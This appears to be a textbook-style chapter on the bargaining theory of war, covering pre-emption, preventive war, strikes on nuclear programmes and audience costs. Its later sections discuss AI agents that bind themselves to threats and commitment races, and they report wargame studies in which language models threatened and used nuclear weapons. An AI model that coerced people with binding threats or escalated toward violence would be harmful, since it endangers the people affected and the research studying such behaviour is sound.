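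One explanation for the rarity is that war usually costs far more than a first strike can gain. In the earlier bargaining example, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and both sides preferred any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 to a war that would cost them 10 each. Suppose instead that A's chance of winning is 65 per cent if it strikes first and 55 per cent if B does. A will accept no less than 55 and B will concede no more than 65, so the range of possible settlements is half as wide. It disappears only when the difference between A's two chances of winning is greater than the two sides' combined costs, here 20 points. If A's chance is 75 per cent when it strikes first and 45 per cent when B does, A wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 55, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

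Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that first-strike advantages seldom outweigh those costs, but that smaller advantages still narrow the range of acceptable settlements and so contribute to wars with other causes. When only a few settlements are acceptable, a coercer that does not know the target's resolve is more likely to ask for too much. Reiter counted the wars in which fear of imminent attack was the main motive, so his figure excludes wars in which it played this smaller part. The argument in *Preemptive War* is close to the view of Fearon, who denied that references to pre-emption are a coherent explanation of war on their own.

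Reiter stressed the political damage from striking first, which raises *a*. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders had a reliable warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed an air strike on Syria. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, because she expected to need American help and doubted it would come if Israel fired first. For her *p* was close to one, so by the strike condition alone she should have attacked unless striking first brought almost no advantage. She judged that losing American support would cancel any gain from the strike, which in effect raised *b* to the level of *c*.

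Governments can also wait, although the strike condition treats the choice as a single decision. A state that is unsure whether an attack is coming can take another day to gather intelligence or talk to the other side. Jervis makes the related point that a state that can survive a first blow can let its rival move first and respond to what it does, instead of acting on a guess. Waiting is less attractive to a state that a single day's delay could ruin, but few states have ever been in that position.

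Under these explanations, the fear could still matter more than Reiter's count suggests. Governments that recognize the danger try to remove it, for example by hiding missiles in submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. If such precautions work, pre-emptive wars will be rare because governments saw a real danger and acted on it. Reiter's count also includes wars between states that had no means of surprising each other. A better measure would be how often crises led to war when both sides feared an imminent attack and striking first offered a large advantage. Nobody has a reliable list of those crises, and there may be only a handful.

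## Prevention: fighting now for fear of later weakness

A government can start a war because it expects to be much weaker later, even if it is sure that nobody is about to attack it. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon does not go that far, but he thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important than pre-emptive ones.

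### A promise the rising side cannot keep

Two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20 per cent chance in a few years. War now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it. Later, the rising state could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state will get at most 30.

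A war now is worth only 30 to the rising state, so it would gladly make concessions to prevent one. But suppose it can hand over only 15 today. The declining state then gets at most 15 + 30 = 45 by waiting and 50 by fighting, so it fights.

Both sides would do better if the rising state handed over the 15 and also promised to split the prize equally later. The declining state would end up with 65 and the rising state with 35. But when the time came, the rising state could get 70 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 50. The declining state can foresee this, so it does not believe the promise.

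Fearon set out this argument in 1995, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended it. In the example, the declining state does better to fight when

*S* > *T* + *c*<sub>R</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>,

where *S* is the fall in what it can expect to win in a war, *T* is the most the rising state can hand over today, and the *c* terms are the costs of war to the rising and declining states. Here *S* is 60 − 20 = 40, and the right-hand side is 15 + 10 + 10 = 35. Several changes would make peace possible.

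| Situation | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Better than the 50 it expects from war? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 + 30 = 45 | No |
| Smaller shift: its later chance of winning is 30 per cent | 15 + 40 = 55 | Yes |
| Slower shift: its chance is 40 per cent after one year and 20 per cent after two, and the rising state pays 15 each year | 15 + 15 + 30 = 60 | Yes |
| Larger transfer: the rising state hands over 25 today | 25 + 30 = 55 | Yes |
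| Binding promise to leave the declining state 40 later | 15 + 40 = 55 | Yes |

A slower shift in power makes a preventive attack less likely because the declining state is still strong enough in the second year to demand another concession. Fearon adds that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that took territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

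These figures assume that the declining state gets the best terms its rival could accept. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms and later leaves the declining state with no more than it could get by fighting. In the example that would be 10, so the rising state would have to hand over 40 today to prevent a war.

In this model, the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is bent on conquest. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, but it need not fear that its rival will attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would then have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

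In 1914 Russia might have wished to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pressed Austria-Hungary harder without fighting, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way.

### Why most shifts in power do not lead to war

The balance of power is always changing, and most changes are peaceful. For example, the United States overtook Britain around the start of the twentieth century without a war between them. Powell explains that a shift has to be both large and fast to cause war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute and both sides care a great deal about the future, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points at once. Ordinary economic growth seldom causes such a jump. Nuclear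 weapons might, and Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether advanced AI could too.

The declining state also has to be confident in its forecast. Suppose that in the original example the rising state might never grow, and that the declining state could then still get up to 70 later. The declining state would have to be almost 90 per cent sure of its own decline before war became the better choice. Governments that persuaded themselves to fight a preventive war may have been more certain about the future than the evidence justified.

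A concession can also cause the shift in power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the disputed land would be stronger in the next dispute. Fearon showed that a state will not always fight before giving up such land. If each piece changes the balance only slightly, the stronger side can take the land piece by piece without provoking a war. A state has more reason to fight over a mountain pass or a river crossing whose loss would weaken it suddenly.

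Powell thinks this kind of argument explains some wars better than a misreading of resolve does. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions partly to find out. The British government grew readier to fight as it became surer of his aims, whereas war should have become less likely if uncertainty had been the main problem. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

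A state may also attack because deterring a rival is expensive. If deterrence would cost 4 units a year for 20 years, or 80 in total, the state might prefer a single war that costs 60 and removes the threat. Powell points out that models of war often leave out the cost of arming, so they miss this motive.

### Japan and the oil embargo

A coercer can cause the decline that makes its target want to fight. Suppose a target would lose 40 by meeting a demand and 50 by going to war. While the coercer only complains, the target can ignore it and lose nothing. If the coercer then cuts off a vital supply, the target expects to lose 60 by waiting, because it will become too weak to refuse any terms.

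The target now prefers war to waiting, but complying is better still, so the pressure should work. However, if the target sees a 30 per cent chance that the coercer will use the same weapon again and take another 60, its expected loss from complying is 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, and it goes to war.

Japan faced a choice like this in 1941. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, which brought British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within reach. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July, Britain and the Dutch did the same, and oil shipments to Japan stopped. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less if it fought a major war.

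On 6 September Japanese leaders agreed to prepare for war and to decide on it if talks with the United States showed no promise by early October. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient whose only hope was a dangerous operation. Most of his colleagues did not think Japan could conquer the United States, but hoped to win quickly and then negotiate from behind a ring of captured territory.

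The talks went on into November. Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, considered a three-month truce with limited trade, which would have slowed the drain on Japan's stocks, but he dropped the idea. On 26 November he presented terms that included Japan's withdrawal from all of Indochina and China. Japanese aircraft carriers were already sailing for Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. On 7 December they attacked Pearl Harbor, so that the American fleet could not interfere while Japan seized the Indies.

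Besides running out of oil, Japan faced a huge American naval building programme, which Congress had approved in 1940. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent of the size of the American one in 1941, and its navy expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Even with a full supply of oil, Japanese admirals would have had some reason to prefer war in 1941 to war in 1944.

Historians disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Those who think it caused the war note that within six weeks of the freeze, Japanese leaders set a deadline for diplomacy, and that they repeatedly discussed the fuel figures. Others, including Michael Barnhart, give more weight to Japan's long drive for an empire that could supply its own raw materials. The timing of the advance to the south supports this second view, since the leadership approved it on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze,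 and accepted that it might mean war with Britain and the United States.

Historians also disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Jonathan Utley argued that the president wanted a flexible system of licences, and that officials such as Dean Acheson turned it into a complete embargo by refusing to release the money Japan needed to pay. Waldo Heinrichs thought the embargo was deliberate and that Roosevelt wanted, among other things, to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Utley is right, the United States put more pressure than its president had chosen on a country that had two years to respond.

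The embargo probably explains the timing of the attack better than it explains the conflict. If oil had kept arriving, Japan could have put off the decision. But it might also have used the oil to conquer more of Asia, so we cannot assume that American restraint would have kept the peace.

Japan is also an awkward case for the theory. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will not start wars, because they gain by waiting. Yet it classes both Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states. The embargo may resolve much of this puzzle for Japan. Its economy and army had been growing for years, but after July 1941 its leaders could estimate when their ships would run out of fuel.

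### When states attack nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapon can quickly change the balance between two rivals, and a state that has one is far more dangerous to attack. A state's enemies therefore have a reason to act before it gets one. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons.

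Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs repeatedly struck the supply of heavy water from occupied Norway to Germany's nuclear programme. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. When Fuhrmann was writing, only two had been what he calls "bolt from the blue" raids, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

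Governments have also prepared or considered attacks they did not carry out. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites, and William Perry, then defence secretary, later said the country had been prepared to risk war with North Korea. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

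The preventive motive can be strong without leading to war, as the American debate over China in the early 1960s shows. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to stop it. His options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China carried out its first nuclear test in 1964.

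Eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing. Kennedy's fears may have been reasonable, but he could not have known that a nuclear-armed China would soon be a useful partner against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union considered its own strike on China during the border crisis of 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. If Soviet hints of an attack brought China back to talks, Moscow got some of what it wanted without risking a strike that might have failed.

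Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in the attacks and serious near-attacks between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Past violent conflict between the two countries made an attack more likely, as did a highly autocratic government in the target. The effect of past conflict was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level in the journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), and other researchers reproduced that result from the same data and code.

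More surprisingly, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Some individual cases seem inconsistent with this. Indian officials feared that other countries would condemn a raid on Kahuta. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy.

Israel itself then bombed the reactor, which suggests how both findings can be true. The United States had less to fear from a Syrian bomb, so it could give more weight to the political consequences of an attack. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will accept consequences that would deter a more distant power. The data may also omit attacks that governments ruled out early.

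### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood idly by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. But the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, was monitoring it. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had used it to make plutonium for weapons.

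In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the raid's effects. She found that it set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam put ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money into the work, and by 1987 his scientists had begun on the weapon itself. The political scientist Scott Silverstone cites the raid as an example of his "preventive war paradox", in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

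Israel's defenders can reply that Iraq never got the bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor, and the slower route had not produced a weapon by 1991, when American bombing and then UN inspections stopped the programme. But that outcome depended on Saddam invading Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. The programme, once open and under inspection, was by then hidden, and the bombing missed some sites because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed.

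The raid also gave other governments a reason to retaliate. Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona but missed.

Syria is a better case for preventive raids. In 2007 Israel heavily damaged Syria's unfinished reactor at al Kibar, and Syria bulldozed the remains to hide the reactor from inspectors. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and few governments condemned the raid. It had depended on North Korea to build the reactor and had no other site that could replace it. Within four years the Syrian government was fighting a civil war, so nobody can tell whether it would eventually have tried again.

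### The strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was much larger and more scattered than either of these. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran for twelve days, and the United States struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan with bombs and missiles. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In July 2026 he announced that the United States would bomb another suspected site, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported.

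Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. By that measure, the attack delayed a possible bomb by about six months. The estimate had not changed after two months of the wider war that began in February 2026, partly because the new campaign concentrated on conventional military targets.

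The estimate depends heavily on uranium whose location nobody outside Iran can confirm. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA thinks about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but its inspectors have not been able to check since June 2025.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

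The UN sanctions reimposed on Iran in September 2025 were meant to restore nuclear inspections, but they helped undermine an agreement that had begun to do so. Iran had suspended cooperation after the twelve-day war, then agreed in Cairo that September to let inspectors into undamaged sites. Later that month, European governments brought back the sanctions, complaining that Iran had neither fully cooperated nor accounted for its uranium. Iran responded by halting the agreement, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, although some inspections continued.

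In November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that their visits could show the United States how well its bombs had worked. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon. A former official, Mohammad Javad Larijani, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, for propulsion systems, but this was not a government decision.

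The threats and the lack of inspections now reinforce each other. Iran says it cannot allow normal monitoring while the United States and Israel threaten to bomb its sites, and without monitoring those two countries have more reason to fear the worst. The clearest example is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the United States did not bomb in June 2025. Satellite images taken in 2026 showed more traffic around it than ever before but did not reveal whether it contained centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). On 26 November Trump named it as a target if American strikes resumed, though he said the United States had seen no real activity there.

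Bombing has not made Iran more willing to concede either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By September they thought Iran had a better sense of the limits of American pressure and of its own leverage over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). These assessments concern Iran's conduct of the war and the talks, and do not show that it has decided to build a bomb.

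### Whether strikes work or harden the target

A strike can make a government less likely to have a bomb in the short term but more likely to have one later. Suppose a government could build a bomb in one year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will decide to. An attack destroys so much equipment that a bomb would now take four years to build, but it also raises that chance to 50 per cent. Two years later the attack looks like a success, because the chance that the government has a bomb is zero instead of 20 per cent. After five years the chance is 50 per cent, unless the attacker has struck again or the government has changed its mind.

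Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq resembles this example. Sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 had more mixed results. The peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime strikes achieved less because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

Past strikes worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb and depended on one or two facilities. But at that stage an attacker also has the weakest evidence that the target will ever build a weapon, and the least legal justification for an attack. If it waits for better evidence, the target may by then have several sites and enough trained scientists to rebuild them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes on an advanced programme may drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

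Hardening is difficult to prove, because a government that rebuilds after a raid may have wanted the bomb all along. The evidence is strongest in Iraq, where Braut-Hegghammer found no weapons programme before the raid. There is little sign of hardening in Syria. Reid Pauly of Brown University gives a general reason to expect it: governments often seek nuclear weapons because they feel insecure, and they are especially reluctant to give them up when the enemies they fear are the ones threatening them. For such a government, giving up the programme would itself be a sudden loss of future strength, and its enemies cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit that loss.

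Iran had an advanced programme, many sites and trained scientists, so past experience suggests that the strikes of 2025 brought a short delay and a high risk of concealment. If inspectors eventually find the uranium still buried at Isfahan, the strikes will have delayed the programme but also caused a long gap in inspections. The attackers will have made the programme harder to stop if Iran has moved the uranium to a site that nobody is watching.

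## Commitment: threats that cannot be withdrawn

A government that publicly names its next target, as Trump did with Pickaxe Mountain, will find it embarrassing to do nothing if the other side ignores its demands. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes war more likely if the other side refuses, because the coercer will find it harder to back down. Coercers often commit themselves this way on purpose, and the danger is greatest when the other side is doing it too.

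### The game of Chicken

Game theorists study this problem with a game called Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | Ben dares | Ben swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Anna dares | Both crash and get −9 | Anna gets 5, Ben gets 1 |
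| Anna swerves | Anna gets 1, Ben gets 5 | Both get 3 |

Let *p* now be the chance that Ben will dare. Anna expects 5 − 14*p* from daring and 3 − 2*p* from swerving, so daring is better for her only if *p* is below one in six.

Suppose Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben is watching. She can no longer swerve, so Ben gets −9 by daring and 1 by swerving. He swerves, so Anna gets 5 and has gained by giving up a choice.

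Throwing out her steering wheel works for Anna only if Ben sees it in time and can still steer. If he has already thrown out his own, they crash. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ben has done this, and expects them both to swerve if neither does. Throwing out her wheel gives her an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. Keeping it and watching Ben gives her 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so she throws it out. If Ben reasons the same way, they crash, although each put the chance of a crash at only 10 per cent.

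If each of them lost 99 instead of 9 in a crash, Anna would throw out her wheel only if she put the chance below about 2 per cent. A worse crash therefore discourages people from binding themselves, but someone who feels sure of being first is still tempted.

A commitment that the opponent cannot see is the worst kind, because it creates danger without deterring the opponent. Germany's plan to seize Liège in 1914, for example, was secret, so it could not deter Russia.

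### Audience costs

Leaders cannot remove their own option to retreat, but they can make retreating politically damaging. In his 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon described a crisis as a contest of endurance, in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

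Suppose a leader would lose 20 by giving way at the start of a crisis and 35 by going to war. Each week of public confrontation adds 5 to the loss from giving way. After four weeks that loss is 40, so the leader would rather fight. The other leader can still concede, unless giving way has become worse than war for them too.

Audience costs can also prevent wars. Leaders who care little about the dispute will back down early, before retreating would do them much political damage, so staying in is a credible signal of resolve. Fearon expected democracies to send this signal better because voters can remove a leader who backs down. But most autocrats can face audience costs too, if powerful insiders can punish them and foreign governments can see this.

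Survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) support part of the theory. Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. Disapproval was stronger if the president backed down after fighting had begun, but a show of force beforehand did not increase it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that this last result fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders escalate step by step before any fighting starts and each step increases the disapproval they would face for backing down.

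Clear examples of threats that leaders could not withdraw are rare in real crises since 1945. Leaders usually avoid such threats because they think them imprudent. Trump's "fire and fury" threat, for example, did not oblige him to attack North Korea. Voters seem to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. They may also want their country to stand firm whether or not the leader has made a threat. An authoritarian opponent may not understand that a democratic leader has put his career at risk.

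Audience costs could be large even though examples of them are rare. If leaders expected severe punishment for backing down, they would seldom make public threats they might have to abandon, so few would ever be punished. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes continuing disputes over whether leaders are punished in this way and how researchers could find out. The evidence suggests that public threats make retreat harder but rarely make it impossible.

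### Agents that can bind themselves

An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal with little supervision, might commit itself to a threat more firmly than any politician could. A president can always break his word, but a program could rewrite its own code so that it will carry out the threat whatever happens, and do so in a fraction of a second, leaving an opponent little time to notice. People may also find machines' threats more believable because they are harder to withdraw. Payne, whose simulated crises are discussed later in this section, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

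The ability to make binding promises would let agents that distrust each other cooperate. But it would also let them make credible threats, which could encourage extortion and brinkmanship, as Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

Their example of ransomware, in which a hacker locks a victim's data and demands payment, shows that a binding promise can help a coercer. Suppose the data are worth 100 to the victim and the hacker demands 40. If the victim sees only a 30 per cent chance of getting the data back after paying, the expected benefit is 30, which is less than the demand, so the victim refuses. If the hacker can guarantee to return the data, the benefit rises to 100 and the victim pays.

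Hammond and colleagues also warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if the weapons' owners could attach credible threats to complicated demands. Others can also exploit an inflexible promise to be generous. They give the non-AI example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp some people blamed for its bankruptcy. But they note that an agent that uses commitments carefully is generally better off with them.

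### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries that agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences might compete to commit themselves first. He calls this a commitment race. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. When two of these agents meet, whichever commits itself first can take advantage of the other.

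If Ben can predict what Anna will do by reading her code, he will respond to her choice as if she had already made it, so she effectively moves first even if they act at the same moment. Studying an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage. Each agent has a reason to commit before learning much about the other, or before thinking carefully about what it is committing to.

An obvious defence against threats is a policy of never giving in to them. Suppose a coercer would gain 40 if its target gave in and lose 5 by carrying out the threat. The coercer gains on average from making the threat if the target gives in more than one time in nine. A target known for almost always refusing should therefore receive few threats. People can protect a reputation for toughness by refusing, but a program might be able to prove its policy by showing its code.

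The policy requires a definition of a threat, and two agents may define it differently. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide, and the second can use no more than 50 of them. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing them fairly. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each agent gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33.

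If the first agent treats any offer below 67 as bullying and the second treats any offer below 50 the same way, their minimum demands add up to 117, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Each agent might then punish the other, believing that it was resisting extortion.

A less rigid policy reduces this danger. The second agent can accept a demand for 67 with a probability slightly below 75 per cent. The first agent then expects slightly less than 0.75 × 67 = 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than the second agent thinks fair. They still reach a deal almost three times in four, while a flat refusal would never produce one. But when they fail to agree, they lose everything they could have shared.

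It is hard to say how serious the danger is. People rarely make ruinous threats in everyday life, and any agent intelligent enough to be dangerous might also recognize the danger. Committing first is a poor strategy against agents that refuse to be bullied, so the race to commit should slow down if there are enough such agents. Kokotajlo replies that programs could make more drastic commitments than people can, and that early AI systems might do so before they were wise enough to see the danger.

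There is no agreed solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could avoid pressure from another agent by making its commitment before simulating that agent. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

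### Making the crash less costly

Anna and Ben both want to avoid a crash, so they might agree in advance to toss a coin and let the loser swerve. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will want to give up an expected win for an even chance of winning. Each also has a reason to claim to be confident that the other will swerve, whatever they believe.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way round this called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Here, the two sides agree to change the payoffs so that, however they play, neither does worse than it would have done before. They don't have to agree on who will win. In the original version, people instruct representatives, which could be AI systems, to play the altered game for them.

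Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply a version of the idea to Chicken. They add a third option for Ben, conceding completely, which gives Anna 8 and Ben nothing. Ben would never choose this on his own, because swerving is always better for him, but it would increase the two drivers' combined payoff.

Before the race, Anna and Ben agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they bind themselves to act on the result. If Anna writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes completely and Anna gives him 3 of her 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether there is a real crash, with a 5 in 12 chance, or both swerve.

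| What they choose | Original payoffs (Anna, Ben) | New payoffs (Anna, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Anna dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Anna swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same as before. Daring is still better for Anna only if she thinks the chance that Ben will dare is below one in six. If both drivers play as they would have originally, neither can lose from the agreement, and they do not have to agree about who would have won.

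*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites a related idea that deals with threats more directly, Tobias Baumann's 2017 proposal to deflect them with "surrogate goals". A company might program its AI negotiator to treat deleting a worthless file as just as bad as destroying the company's real data. If the file is slightly easier to attack, an extortionist has reason to threaten the file instead. The negotiator gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the company loses only the file.

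DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that renegotiate. The programs first compute the outcome of their usual strategies, and if it would be wasteful for both, they switch to a better outcome.

All these proposals need commitments that the other side can check. In the Chicken example, Anna has to be sure that Ben will concede when the agreement requires it, and Ben has to be sure that she will pay him. Rival governments rarely trust each other that much, although programs that can read each other's code might not need that trust. The two sides must also play the new game as they would have played the old one. If Anna became more reckless because a crash would now do less harm, Ben could end up worse off. The method cannot help when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, because nothing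 can then make both better off.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI systems handle threats by having the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do, then chose an action without seeing its opponent's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

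Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents reduced their level of force on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and kept it the same or raised it after the other 73 per cent. Because the 73 per cent includes opponents that carried on as before, the count does not establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25 per cent of actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from warnings to actual strikes.

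Even the 27 per cent may overstate how often the threats worked. The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession. At most, they returned their forces to their original positions, which they did in 7 per cent of their choices. Opponents might also have reduced their level of force without a threat, so a fair test would compare similar turns with and without one. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, often without backing them up, so the result mostly describes how opponents treated one model's warnings.

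Facing a believable opponent did not always make a model cautious. Two copies of Claude, which usually did what they had announced, were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as believable but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. One game per pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict or calm it, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

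Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that ended on a set turn. In one of those eight, its reasoning was that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. Like a commitment, a deadline removes the option of waiting to see what the opponent does.

The rules may have encouraged this behaviour. The side that used more force in a turn gained territory, so a model that backed down lost territory. Some scenarios also told the models that giving way would invite challenges elsewhere. Random accidents sometimes raised the level of force but never lowered it. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and criticises Payne's totals for combining these with the models' own choices. Payne does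 report that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, and that only Gemini chose to launch one.

Later work suggests that the design of the game strongly affects whether AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of picking them from a list. In two versions of a border crisis, the players avoided war. In a third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

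*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested single decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent.

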